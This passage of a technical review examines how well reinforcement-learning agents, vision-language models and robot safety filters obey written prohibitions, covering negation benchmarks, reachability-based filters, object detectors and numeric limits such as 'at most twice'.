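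These figures are rewards, not violation counts. An agent could break the condition and still complete the task. One that crossed a single lava tile and then reached the key scored almost the same as one that wandered safely for the same number of steps and never arrived. León and colleagues ran separate controls in the Minecraft-style world to check whether agents followed instructions about unseen objects. Two of the four standard networks did, and so did three of the four with a separate goal stream. The experiment is decent evidence that some networks can apply "avoid" to a new object, but it doesn't show how often they still touch it.

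### Pretrained models and "no dog"

The agents so far learned their language from scratch. Pretrained models that link text with images have often done no better with "not", even though the word appears in many of the sentences they were trained on.

CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, converts images and captions into vectors in a shared space, and training gives matching pairs a high cosine similarity. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark that tests such models on about 79,000 examples from photographs, videos and medical scans. One task is to retrieve images for queries such as "a beach with no people". Another is to choose the correct caption for an image from four that differ in what they affirm or deny, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

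The best of the five CLIP-type models tested reached only 39% on the caption task. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly in 82% of cases when the right caption was affirmative and in 3% when it was negative. Most models often picked a caption that denied something visible in the photograph. If a model ignores "not", the caption "This image does not include a dog" fits a photograph of a dog better than the true caption, "This image does not include a cat", because the photograph shows a dog and no cat.

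ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation, failed differently. It separated negative captions from affirmative ones but barely distinguished which object was absent, so "not a dog" and "not a cat" had almost the same vector.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Know "No" Better* (2025) attributes the problem to training data. Only about 0.7% of the captions in LAION-400M, a dataset often used to train public versions of CLIP, contain a negation, since people rarely caption a photograph with what it doesn't show. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that more data would not be enough, because the problem also lies in how these models compare images with text.

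Fine-tuning results give each side some support. Alhamoud and colleagues generated millions of negated captions, and training on them raised CLIP's recall on negated queries from 48.0% to 57.8%. But the same amount of original data, without the added negations, raised it to 54.5%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on the negated captions. The caption task gives better evidence that the training data matters. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 54.4% with negated captions and multiple-choice training, and fell to 34.7% with ordinary captions, though the improved model still chose wrongly almost half the time. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports that two earlier methods each handled one type of negation, concerning either things present in an image or things absent from it, and did worse than the original CLIP on the other type.

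Other work suggests that CLIP's vectors already contain much of the information needed to recognise negation. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), the vectors for "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" lie close together but look separable. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a direction in CLIP's vector space that corresponds to negation, and uses it to correct the model's behaviour without fine-tuning.

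Larger models only sometimes handle negation better. Going from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not improve CLIP-type models on NegBench. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that answer questions about images on 7,379 two-choice questions. All the model families struggled with negated questions, but as models grew, performance first fell and then rose. Newer and larger models may therefore do considerably better than those tested.

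### A similarity score measures topic

NegBench's results don't apply directly to the similarity methods of Lou and colleagues and of TTCT, because those methods compare a constraint with the agent's behaviour using language encoders that were never trained on images. Alhamoud and colleagues also examined a text-only sentence encoder, which clearly separated affirmative captions from negated ones along one axis and different objects along another. So a sentence encoder can represent "not" well, but a similarity score can lose this information.

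Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for the topic "lava" and one for whether the sentence forbids or permits. A ban on lava might be (0.9, 0.3) and permission to cross lava (0.9, −0.3). The description "The agent is on lava" neither forbids nor permits anything, so it would be (1, 0). Its cosine similarity to the ban is

0.9 / √(0.9² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.95

and its similarity to the permission is exactly the same, because the sign of the second number makes no difference. No threshold could separate the two. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers and real descriptions are not perfectly neutral, but the score will still be a poor guide to permission whenever the topic dominates it.

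In an invented example, the text "You may cross lava but not water" might have a similarity of 0.58 to "The agent is on lava", 0.61 to "The agent is on water" and 0.20 to "The agent is on grass". At Lou and colleagues' threshold of 0.4, the predictor would penalise both lava and water. On the example map, the agent would learn to take the long route over grass, although the text allows the short one. A violation count would not reveal this mistake. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would give the right answer here, but another phrasing could easily make the lava score higher than the water score.

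Fine-tuning can correct this for sentences in the training set. If a designer pairs "You may cross lava but not water" with "Never water" as a match and with "Never lava" as a mismatch, the encoder will learn to place the sentence near the water bans. How it handles a sentence outside the training set depends on whether it has learned a general rule or memorised particular sentences, as with the teddy.

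Benchmarks of written constraints rarely test whether an agent understands "not". When every text forbids something, an agent can ignore "not" and simply avoid any hazard the text mentions. That is enough to obey "never lava", or the same ban with a new noun, so the failures on negated goals may overstate how hard plain bans are. The agent needs to understand "not" when the same text also permits something.

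A policy network that receives the whole embedding could, in principle, use the number for permission. But if its penalties during training come from a similarity score, it will learn to avoid whatever the score penalises. The yes-or-no model in Wang and colleagues' SMALL could catch such errors.

### Robots and the word "except"

VLA models build on pretrained vision-language models, so they may inherit the same weakness. The benchmark in *From Intention to Execution* (2025) included negated instructions for such models. The most detailed results come from *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a simulation benchmark called NegaBench.

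NegaBench has ten scenarios, in which the instruction excludes an object, an attribute or a location, draws a comparison, or combines several constraints. A typical instruction is "place any food except the chips on the plate". The robot succeeds only if it completes the task without violating any exclusion. Li and colleagues call the exclusions constraints, but in examples like the chips instruction, the exclusion mainly determines which object the robot should choose. The results are therefore better evidence of how robots handle "not X" as a goal than of how they handle "never X" as a prohibition.

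The table shows success rates in per cent for three VLA models. "Plain" means that the researchers fine-tuned the model on affirmative instructions only.

| Model | Affirmative instructions, plain | Negated, plain | Negated, after training on negated demonstrations | Negated, after NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.1 | 1.1 | 68.9 | 57.8 |
| π0 | 68.2 | 15.4 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| π0.5 | 92.8 | 2.6 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

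The plain models could do the tasks but almost always failed when the instruction contained an exclusion. Their success rates of 1% to 3% suggest that naming the excluded food made the robot more likely to pick it, since a robot that ignored the text and picked a food at random would often have avoided the chips. Hill and colleagues' agent responded to "teddy" in the same way. On a physical robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 91.6% of trials with affirmative instructions and 12.4% with negated ones.

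Li and colleagues' remedy, NegaAlign, needs no new demonstrations. For each negated instruction, the designer lists affirmative instructions that would satisfy it, such as placing the hamburger or the fries, and one that would violate it, such as placing the chips. The method adds small layers to the model and trains them until the negated instruction affects how the model processes the image in the same way as one of the acceptable instructions. On the physical robot, success with negated instructions rose to 88.8%, and affirmative instructions worked about as well as before.

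That is a large practical improvement, but it isn't zero-shot generalisation. Li and colleagues aim to adapt a model to a given set of negated instructions, and the model achieves the high success rates after this adaptation. The training also supplies a list of acceptable choices for each phrase, which an agent could memorise without understanding "not". A test of understanding would leave some exclusions out of the adaptation, for example by training on "except the chips" and testing on "except the fries".

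The experiments also help locate the failure. When Li and colleagues prevented π0.5's image representation from drawing on the text, the model's actions no longer distinguished acceptable instructions from excluded ones. Cutting the action generator's own access to the text made little difference in the deeper layers. When they kept the new layers but removed the training that aligned the image representation, success with negated instructions was only 21.4%. Evidently, correcting a model's representation of the sentence is not enough if the correction doesn't reach its representation of the scene.

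### What rewriting can repair

Another option is to remove the "not" before the instruction reaches the robot. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, look at the scene and rewrite each negated instruction as an affirmative one. For example, "any food except the chips" might become "the hamburger". This raised the plain π0.5 model's success on negated instructions from 2.6% to 55.7%, although the researchers had trained neither model on negated robot instructions. This is the closest result to zero-shot success on NegaBench.

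Li and colleagues conclude that rewriting is not an effective solution in this setting, since NegaAlign did much better. That seems too pessimistic about rewriting in general. The rewriter reduced success with affirmative instructions from 92.8% to 71.6%, so many of its mistakes had nothing to do with negation. The success rate with rewriting was 94% when the instruction excluded an attribute but only 25.5% on comparisons. A larger model would probably make fewer errors, but it would slow the robot down.

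A standing prohibition can't be turned into a single target, because it has to hold whatever the agent is trying to reach, but a language model can still simplify it. Lou and colleagues' system already uses GPT-3.5 to condense each constraint, and a good condenser would turn "You may cross lava but not water" into "Do not step on water". The forbidden surface is then the only one mentioned, so a similarity score becomes useful again. The same step could handle "Lava is not off limits, but water is". This is an argument rather than an experimental result. Lou and colleagues showed that condensing reduced violations on one map, but they did not separate out texts that mix bans with permissions.

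Condensing can fail even if the language model reads perfectly. "Lava is fine today" contains no ban, so the condenser needs a way to output "no constraint". If it returns any sentence about lava, the predictor may penalise lava. "No water unless you are carrying the key" loses its exception if the condenser shortens it to "no water". If the condenser drops a "not", the later parts of the system will enforce the wrong rule because they have no access to the original sentence.

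A direct test would use pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "You may cross lava but not water" and "You may cross water but not lava". On the example map, an agent that understands both sentences should take the short route under the first and the middle route under the second. An agent that avoids every surface mentioned would take the long route both times, and one that seeks out every surface mentioned would break at least one of the two rules.

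## Do prohibitions transfer to hazards never seen in training?

Suppose a user types "Do not step on ice" to an agent that trained only on bans of lava and water, and the map contains ice. The agent could fail to interpret the word, recognise the ice or avoid it. A text encoder trained from scratch has no training examples of the word "ice", so its output for that word is close to arbitrary. A pretrained encoder has a useful representation of the word, but the agent still has to connect it with certain pale tiles in its view. Even if the agent recognises the ice, it may never have learned to walk around it, because stepping on ice carried no penalty in training.

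Whether a hazard is new also depends on which component of the system is considered. In one of the experiments below, the moka pot was new to the network that learned to avoid things, but the encoder that supplied this network's input had probably processed many pictures of moka pots. POLCO could not benefit from such earlier exposure because its list of hazards was fixed. The systems in this section all use a large pretrained model's knowledge of objects, and they differ mainly in how they turn that knowledge into avoidance.

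### A safety filter conditioned on a sentence

Tabbara and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained a safety filter for a simulated robot arm whose controller ignores the constraint. The filter is based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control theory method for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable.

The method starts from a function h(s) that is positive in safe states and negative in forbidden ones. For "avoid the wine bottle", h is the distance between the arm and the bottle minus a small threshold. The value of a state is the worst margin on the best available path:

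V(s) = max over policies of min over t of h(s_t)

If the threshold is 2 cm and the safest path takes the arm 12, 7, 4 and then 5 cm from the bottle, the margins are 10, 5, 2 and 3 cm, so the value is the smallest margin, 2 cm. A negative value means the arm can't avoid hitting the bottle. When the text names two objects, h uses the distance to the nearer one.

A network called the critic learns to estimate this value for each proposed action. Its target for an action a_t in state s_t is

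y = (1 − γ) h(s_t) + γ min{ h(s_t), max over a of Q(s_{t+1}, a) }

where Q is the critic's own estimate and γ is a discount factor. The minimum preserves the worst margin, so safe steps can't offset a collision, as in GenZ-LTL.

In the camera-based version, the critic receives the constraint and the scene through the encoder of π0.5, the pretrained VLA model from the experiments on negated instructions. The encoder produces 968 lists of 2,048 numbers, which the filter averages into a single list. Because the encoder processes the text together with two camera views and the arm's position, the critic can give the same scene a high value under "avoid the milk box" and a low value under "avoid the wine bottle".

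At run time, the filter executes the proposed action if the critic's estimate is above a small safety threshold. Otherwise it samples alternatives, discards those below the threshold and executes the remaining one closest to the proposed action. If none passes, it uses a second network, the actor, which was trained only to maximise safety.

Training still required labels. The function h came from the simulator's exact object positions, even for the camera-based filter, so training on a new hazard would require a way to measure the distance to it.

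### How well it obeyed familiar bans

The filter trained with bans on a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book in two of the tasks: Safe Grab, where the arm moves a block to a goal region, and Safe Wipe, where it wipes dirt off a table. Tabbara and colleagues compared one filter for all constraints with specialised filters, one per object, that received no text. They also trained versions that received exact object positions and a code for the banned objects instead of images and text. All figures are percentages, from 50 scenes per task. "Overrides" is the share of steps on which the filter replaced the proposed action.

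| Filter | Grab: collisions | Grab: success | Grab: overrides | Wipe: collisions | Wipe: dirt removed | Wipe: overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 100 | – | 84 | 62 | – |
| Specialised, exact positions | 48 | 62 | 18 | 18 | 15 | 20 |
| Single, exact positions | 46 | 60 | 9 | 48 | 9 | 19 |
| Specialised, cameras | 56 | 54 | 19 | 58 | 6 | 18 |
| Single, cameras and text | 46 | 40 | 18 | 72 | 6 | 13 |

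The filter that reads text reduced collisions in both tasks, but it was unreliable even on bans from its training. In Safe Wipe, it prevented few collisions and also stopped nearly all of the wiping.

In Safe Grab, the single filter collided just as often when it had exact positions and an explicit code for the banned object, so much of the difficulty lay in avoiding the object rather than in reading the prohibition or recognising what it banned. In one recurring failure, the arm steered away from one banned object and hit another close by. Perception mattered more in Safe Wipe, where exact positions cut the single filter's collision rate from 72% to 48%. The camera-based filter had no depth information, so it often couldn't tell whether the arm was touching an object or passing in front of it.

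Neither the single filter nor the specialised filters were consistently better. With cameras, the single filter had more collisions than the specialised ones in Safe Wipe and fewer in Safe Grab. Its 10-percentage-point advantage there amounts to five scenes. The single filter does have a practical advantage, because each specialised one takes three to five days to train and can't accept a ban on anything else.

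Some episodes banned one object and others banned two, as in "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". For two objects, the specialised filters ran together and followed whichever gave the lowest safety value. Tabbara and colleagues pool the results for one and two objects and don't describe holding out any pair from training. It is therefore hard to judge from these figures how well the single filter follows a double ban, and its ability to follow a new combination is untested.

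### Moka pots, yellow books and white boxes

To test new hazards, Tabbara and colleagues replaced the three objects with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. They then repeated the same-scene control from the start of this report, in which the controller drives the arm towards a banned object and a permitted one in turn. The table adds the results for Safe Wipe.

| Task and objects | Touched the permitted object | Touched the banned object | Difference |
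|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Grab, familiar | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| Safe Grab, new | 60% | 52% | 8 points |
| Safe Wipe, familiar | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| Safe Wipe, new | 70% | 56% | 14 points |

Tabbara and colleagues conclude that such filters "exhibit partial transfer to unseen constraint instances", and they limit the claim to the constraint families they tested. That description fits the results, though it may overstate the transfer in Safe Grab. The controller was heading straight for the object, so without a filter it would presumably have touched it almost every time. On that assumption, the filter stopped 48% of the approaches to a banned new object and 40% of the approaches to a permitted one. Most of the transfer looks like general caution around objects, with little sensitivity to which one the text named.

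In Safe Wipe, the difference between the two objects shrank only slightly, but contact with both became more common. The researchers infer that the filter intervened less overall. They give no intervention rates for new objects, which would have tested this directly.

The samples are probably too small to show whether any selectivity remained. All the percentages are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 scenes per test, as in the main evaluation. If so, the difference for new objects is four runs in Safe Grab and seven in Safe Wipe, and either could plausibly be due to chance.

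Some of the objects are also newer to the filter than others. It had trained on "black book" and "milk box", so "yellow book" and "white box" each contain a familiar noun. Only the moka pot is a new hazard in both name and shape. The paper doesn't report its results separately, so it is unclear whether the remaining selectivity came mainly from the book and the box.

The results for a third task, Stack Blocks, are more encouraging, but the task is less like a prohibition. The text is "grasp the red cube", and the filter treats being away from that cube as a failure. The table shows how often the camera-based filter made the arm pick up three blocks in the right order.

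| Blocks and text | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Familiar colours | 80% |
| Cubes in new colours | 82% |
| Cylinders in new colours | 72% |
| The same cylinders, but the text says "cube" | 64% |
| A cube and a cylinder of the same colour | 62% |

Tabbara and colleagues infer from these results that the filter uses both colour and shape. However, the filter could get the order right without the text, by always steering to the farther block first. One of the three blocks is the base of the stack, and the named block is always the farther of the other two at the start of each episode. The researchers arranged this so that the unfiltered controller would always make a mistake. Naming the nearer block in half the scenes would remove the shortcut.

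The version with four blocks is harder to solve this way. Even if the filter always rejects the nearest block, it has two candidates left, and then two again at the next stage, so guessing would give the right order about 25% of the time. The filter scored 64% with familiar colours and 44% with new ones. That is better evidence that the text had some effect on blocks in new colours, although the filter never completed a full stack with them.

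The averaging step may be a bottleneck, since it could discard information about where things are. The researchers tried a learned weighting instead. In Safe Grab with familiar objects, contact with the permitted object rose from 74% to 84%, while contact with the banned one stayed at 26%. In Safe Wipe, the difference between the two nearly vanished. Learned weighting would also have needed roughly 740 GB to store the training data, instead of 0.8 GB. The researchers did not report trying it on new objects, so it is unclear whether a better summary of the scene would improve transfer.

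### Adding the ban to the robot's instructions

It would be simpler to append "do not touch the wine bottle" to the robot's task, but the VLA model may not obey. Tabbara and colleagues give two examples from π0.5. Told "do not hit or grasp any object", the robot tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a white box on the way. Told to open a drawer without touching anything else, it picked up the bowl and put it on top of the drawer.

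They suggest that the model ignored the constraints because its training data contained nothing like them. This is plausible because VLA models handle negated instructions poorly before special training. But two examples can't establish how often this happens, and neither tests a prohibition cleanly. In the first, the ban on grasping any object contradicted the task if the task required moving the bowl, though hitting the box was still a clear violation. In the second, the robot didn't do the task either, so it may have ignored the whole sentence and not just the constraint.

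The same researchers have most of what they need to properly measure whether a written ban changes the robot's behaviour. They recorded 5,000 episodes of π0.5 working in crowded scenes with ordinary task instructions, and 88.6% included contact with an object they had designated as off limits. The robot received no text about those objects, so these episodes show only its default behaviour. The researchers would still need to repeat them with the ban added, and again with a ban on a different object.

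### Can a vision-language model recognise a violation?

Nobody can write a distance formula h(s) for every hazard. "Don't spill anything" and "don't leave the stack unstable" would be hard to express this way, even in a simulator. If a vision-language model could detect whether a scene violates a written prohibition, designers could use its outputs to train a filter for almost any such rule.

Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven such models on 500 images from their robot episodes, half of which showed a violation. Each model received two camera views and a ban on one or two of the three familiar objects. The prompt explained that indirect contact, tilting and toppling all counted as violations. The table shows some of the results.

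| Model | Violations detected | Safe scenes judged safe | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56% | 95% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 91% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33% | 95% | 64% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 86% | 36% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Even the most accurate model missed 44% of the violations. A filter trained on its answers would learn from many examples that wrongly labelled knocking over the bottle as acceptable. Lou and colleagues' predictor missed far fewer violations, but its task was much simpler and the scene was already described in words. The vision-language models had to work out from the images which objects were touching, and many did this badly. Gemini correctly identified the object closest to the gripper 73% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 52% of the time.

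Gemini detected only 38% of the violations when shown windows of ten frames, even though collisions are easier to spot when the objects are moving. The researchers conclude that these models are promising as a source of rough training labels but not reliable enough to define what a filter should prevent. Newer models may do better, and the test would be easy to repeat.

Warning of a collision beforehand is also more useful than detecting one in progress. *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examined whether CLIP, the image–caption model described in the section on negation, could provide such a warning. During training, CLIP compared images of a simulated car with captions describing good and bad situations, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". CLIP's weights stayed fixed, and the driving policy received neither the images nor the captions.

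The scores influenced training in two ways. Resemblance to the good captions earned the agent a small bonus. Resemblance to the bad ones, averaged over each round of training, helped to set the weight λ of the penalty for collisions. That weight rises or falls with

g = (J_C − d) + η (c̄ − τ)

where J_C is the average collision cost, d is its limit, c̄ is the average bad-caption score and τ is a reference level. With the values from one set of runs, the CLIP term was 0.01 × (0.624 − 0.5), or about 0.001. The typical difference between the cost and its limit was about 15, so the CLIP term made practically no difference. Averaging would have been a problem even with a perfect score, because it removes all information about when the danger occurred.

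Tetteh and Fleming counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the limit.

| Environment | Catastrophes without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 points |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Safety-Gym | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

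The improvement in the hardest setting is probably real, but its size is uncertain because two sets of runs with the same configuration differed by about 8 points. Some of the improvement may have come from inactivity, since 28.6% of the episodes with CLIP had no collisions and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it. In the easy setting, catastrophes more than doubled, and the researchers haven't identified the cause.

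Tetteh and Fleming looked for early warnings in a separate racing environment. A score that warned of collisions should be higher in the steps before contact than at other times, but all the CLIP scores were lower on average, including the one for captions about crashing. This fits their audit of a similar score in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, described earlier. However, the agents never completed a stage of the racing route, and Tetteh and Fleming did not look for early warnings in MetaDrive.

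This study doesn't test new prohibitions, because the captions were the same throughout and the MetaDrive evaluation used scenarios from the training pool. It is relevant to the hope that a pretrained model could recognise any hazard that someone can describe. In the racing environment, the model's scores did not indicate that a crash was coming, even though a caption described exactly that.

### Showing the robot a picture

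A user can avoid the problem of connecting words with objects by giving the robot a picture of what must not happen. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that takes such a picture. The filter also uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but it learns inside a world model, a network that predicts how the robot's observations will change with its actions.

The filter measures how similar the current situation is to the forbidden picture, using cosine similarity between their representations. Raw similarity worked poorly, so the researchers trained a small extra network on images with known object positions to bring out the features that matter for safety. They then used pairs of images, labelled as showing the same failure or not, to set a similarity threshold that catches a desired share of true matches, such as 90%. The threshold guarantees this share for the similarity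 test, but the guarantee doesn't cover the filter's predictions about the future.

Any image from the robot's recorded experience can serve as the forbidden one during training, so the filter is trained on a huge variety of constraints. In a simulated driving task, its evasive manoeuvres kept the car safe for 92.4% of the starting positions where safety was possible. A filter trained for one fixed region achieved 90.8%, so the flexibility did not measurably reduce safety. On a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, the filter could protect a region that lay between two regions for which the researchers had trained fixed filters, and which none of the fixed filters treated as forbidden.

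These are good results, but the forbidden pictures only ever showed a familiar hazard, the car or the chocolates, in a new position. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the images come from the world model's training, and that unseen constraints remain an open problem.

A picture can also be ambiguous where a sentence would be clear. A photograph of chocolates next to a wine glass could mean "keep chocolates out of this corner" or "keep chocolates away from the glass". In the sweeping task, the extra network was trained on the positions of the chocolates, so the filter would presumably enforce the first rule, whichever one the user intended.

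### Leaving recognition to a detector

Another option is to give the prohibition in words but compute how to avoid the hazard instead of learning it. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024), a mobile robot receives a command such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". OWLv2, a pretrained detector that finds objects in an image from a description, draws a box around the area. The robot projects the box onto its floor map as a no-go zone, and a reachability program recalculates which positions and headings are safe.

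No part of this system is trained on prohibitions. The program treats both a coffee spill and a wall as regions of the map to plan around, so it needs no new skill to avoid a new hazard. Recalculation took about three seconds in one test. When the user gave the command too late, the robot entered the prohibited zone and could only leave it as quickly as possible.

Santos and colleagues also ran the robot's ordinary planner with the same no-go zones but without the safety filter. The robot collided with an obstacle in one simulated home and drove over a forbidden rug in another, while the full system respected both kinds of constraint. So correct recognition was not enough to prevent violations here either. These demonstrations covered only a handful of scenes, so they can't give reliable violation rates.

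The detector's main weakness was handling vague wording. For a home workout area, "floormat and weights" produced a no-go zone 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room.

Feng and colleagues address this by having a language model, GPT-4o, fill in a form before their navigation system detects any objects. The form has fields for the type of constraint, the object, a minimum distance, and limits on forward and turning speed. "Move slowly on the carpet" becomes an entry for the carpet with a speed limit. One segmentation model then identifies the object from the words, and a second finds its precise edges. The filter simulates possible movements a short way ahead and intervenes if the proposed movement would break a limit.

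Their comparison includes a robot that avoids physical obstacles but ignores the text.

| Type of constraint (number of runs) | Obeyed, text ignored | Obeyed, full system | Reached the goal safely, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go under an object (25) | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance from an object (10) | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly near an object (30) | 17% | 93% | 90% |
| Two constraints together (15) | 33% | 93% | 73% |

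In the control, which had no text, the robot still stayed out from under tables and trees in 80% of runs, so the 100% in that row is weaker evidence of obedience than the same figure in the row below. For distances and speeds, the text clearly improved compliance. The researchers also tried Santos and colleagues' detector with their own filter. For plain no-go zones, the detector's oversized areas kept the robot from reaching the goal in time in 45% of runs, compared with 5% for the full system.

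These results are much better than those of the learned filter for the robot arm, but the problems were easier. A wheeled robot on a flat floor can nearly always stop, and in simulation it had perfect sensors. An arm has to keep every joint clear of objects in three dimensions while one of its cameras moves with it.

These systems have no training set of prohibitions, so every hazard is new to the filter. The filter is limited by what the detector can find, because a hazard that the detector misses never gets marked on the map. Rugs, trees, cars and ladders are common in the photographs used to train such detectors. Neither group tested an object that would be unfamiliar to the detector, such as a specialised piece of hospital equipment.

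The form also limits which prohibitions the system can enforce. Feng and colleagues point out that a designer can add fields, but each new field needs a rule that the filter can check. Their existing rules depend only on the robot's current position and speed. Enforcing "Cross the carpet at most twice" would need a field for the limit and a count of the robot's previous crossings.

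## Do agents respect new limits such as "at most twice"?

"Cross the carpet at most twice" is harder to obey than "keep off the carpet". The robot has to take the number from the sentence, count its crossings, and stop crossing after the second time, even though the carpet looks the same. Misreading the number and losing count are separate errors, and either can make the robot break the rule.

The agent also has to learn what counts as one crossing. If the three lava tiles on the example map's short route lie side by side, a person might say the route crosses the lava once. HazardWorld counts every step onto a lava tile, so the same route uses up a budget of three. Since "cross" and "step on" can mean different things, an agent can only learn what to count from the costs it receives in training.

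### Reading the number

POLCO predicts the limit as a real number and learns from the squared error. For "lava at most twice", predictions of 1.9 and 2.1 each add only 0.01 to the loss. But they can affect the agent differently, because the policy receives the predicted limit in two forms.

One is the prediction rounded down to a whole number. The other is the budget mask, which covers the same 7 × 7 cells as the agent's view. In every cell that contains something prohibited, it has the value

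N_t − ĥ_C

where N_t is the number of violations that the agent has counted so far and ĥ_C is the predicted limit. All other cells contain zero. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the mask uses the unrounded prediction.

| Input to the policy | Exact limit of 2 | Prediction of 1.9 | Prediction of 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded limit | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mask value on lava at the start | −2 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
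| After one step on lava | −1 | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| After two steps | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| After three steps | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A prediction of 1.9 is rounded down to 1, which turns "at most twice" into "at most once". A policy that relies on the rounded limit will stop one step early and may take an unnecessary detour. A prediction of 2.1 gives the correct rounded limit, but after two steps the mask is still slightly negative, as if some of the budget were left. A policy that treats every negative value as permission will take a third step. The actual policy may not follow either rule, since it trained with imperfect predictions and may have learned to allow for them. Rounding to the nearest whole number, and using the result for both the limit and the mask, would remove the problem for errors this small.

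HazardWorld's limits run from zero to five in both training and evaluation. Yang and colleagues did not test a limit above five, or leave a number such as three out of training to see whether the agent could fill the gap. If "seven" never appeared in the training sentences, POLCO had no way to learn that seven is more than five.

A pretrained encoder would probably represent "seven" sensibly, but the limit also depends on the words around the number. For example, Dong and colleagues include the constraint "Please touch water less than three times", which sets a limit of two, not three.

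### Keeping count

POLCO adds one to a running total whenever the agent moves onto a cell that the predicted constraint mask marks as prohibited. No network has to remember the earlier steps, so the count doesn't become less accurate as an episode gets longer.

It does depend on the constraint mask. Suppose, as an invented example, that the interpreter misses one contact with lava in ten, independently each time. It would record both of the first two contacts in 81% of episodes, and all of the first five in 59%. In the remaining episodes, an agent that had reached its limit would continue as though it were allowed at least one more contact. Higher limits are therefore harder to keep, even for an agent that reads them correctly.

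When the agent has used exactly its budget, the budget mask is zero on lava cells, just as it is on cells with nothing prohibited. The mask therefore goes blank at the point where the agent has to change its behaviour, and the policy can identify the forbidden tiles only from the constraint mask. This may be why removing the constraint mask raised the excess violation by two thirds in POLCO's ablation, which used exact limits.

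TTCT, the system of Dong and colleagues, has no separate counter, so its trajectory encoder has to represent the number of contacts in the same vector as everything else that has happened. Dong and colleagues nevertheless gave it harder counting problems than HazardWorld's. Besides "quantitative" constraints such as "Never reach grass more than five times", they wrote "mathematical" ones based on hit points. In one, the agent has 25 points, loses 3 for stepping on grass and 2 for stepping on lava, and regains 1 from water.

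Hit points make the order of events matter. Suppose the agent has 6 points left and dies at zero. If it crosses two grass tiles and then water, it dies on the second grass tile. If it touches the water first, it finishes with 1 point. A limit on the episode's total damage would treat these routes the same, so the system has to check the remaining points at every step.

Dong and colleagues illustrate TTCT's counting with the constraint "Lava is dangerous. Don't touch them more than eight times!" TTCT assigned a cost of nearly zero to steps on ordinary floor, a higher cost to steps on lava, and the highest cost to the eighth contact, the last one the limit allows. This pattern is consistent with counting, but a cost that simply rose with every contact would also peak there. Changing "eight" to "five" or "twelve" for the same trajectory would show whether the number in the sentence affects the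 cost.

Their hit-point example is similarly ambiguous. TTCT assigned a higher cost to lava, which took 3 points in this version, than to grass, which took 2. Dong and colleagues conclude that it recognised that lava was more dangerous. But the agent reached the lava later, at steps 13 and 14 rather than steps 3 to 5, and they also report that costs rose as the agent came closer to death. The later steps might have received higher costs regardless of the tile.

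Episode length also affects TTCT's ability to detect violations, which improved at first as trajectories became longer, then declined slightly. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to the encoder's difficulty in capturing information from the whole trajectory. They don't report the effect separately for counting, where it could matter most because a ninth contact with lava usually comes later than a first. They also didn't hold out any numbers, so it is unknown whether TTCT can count towards a limit it wasn't trained on.

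### When the average is two

Even an agent that reads and counts perfectly may have been trained on the wrong objective. A CMDP limits only the average cost per episode, whereas a person who says "at most twice" almost certainly wants the limit to hold in every episode. All four agents below satisfy a CMDP with a limit of two.

| Contacts with lava | Average | Excess violation | Episodes that break "at most twice" |
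|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in every episode | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 in half the episodes, 4 in the others | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 in a third, 3 in the others | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 0 in nine tenths, 20 in the others | 2 | 0 | 10% |

The third row gives the worst case. If the limit is k, an agent that averages k contacts or fewer per episode can break the limit in at most k/(k + 1) of its episodes, because each violating episode contains at least k + 1 contacts. That is zero for "never", two thirds for "at most twice" and five sixths for "at most five times". Excess violation is therefore an exact test of whether an agent obeys a plain ban, but a weaker test as the limit rises.

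Yang and colleagues state that they limit violations in expectation and leave stricter requirements to future work. We therefore can't tell from POLCO's low excess violations how often it broke a budget. Its number of contacts may well have varied much less between episodes than in the table, but only the distribution of contacts could confirm that.

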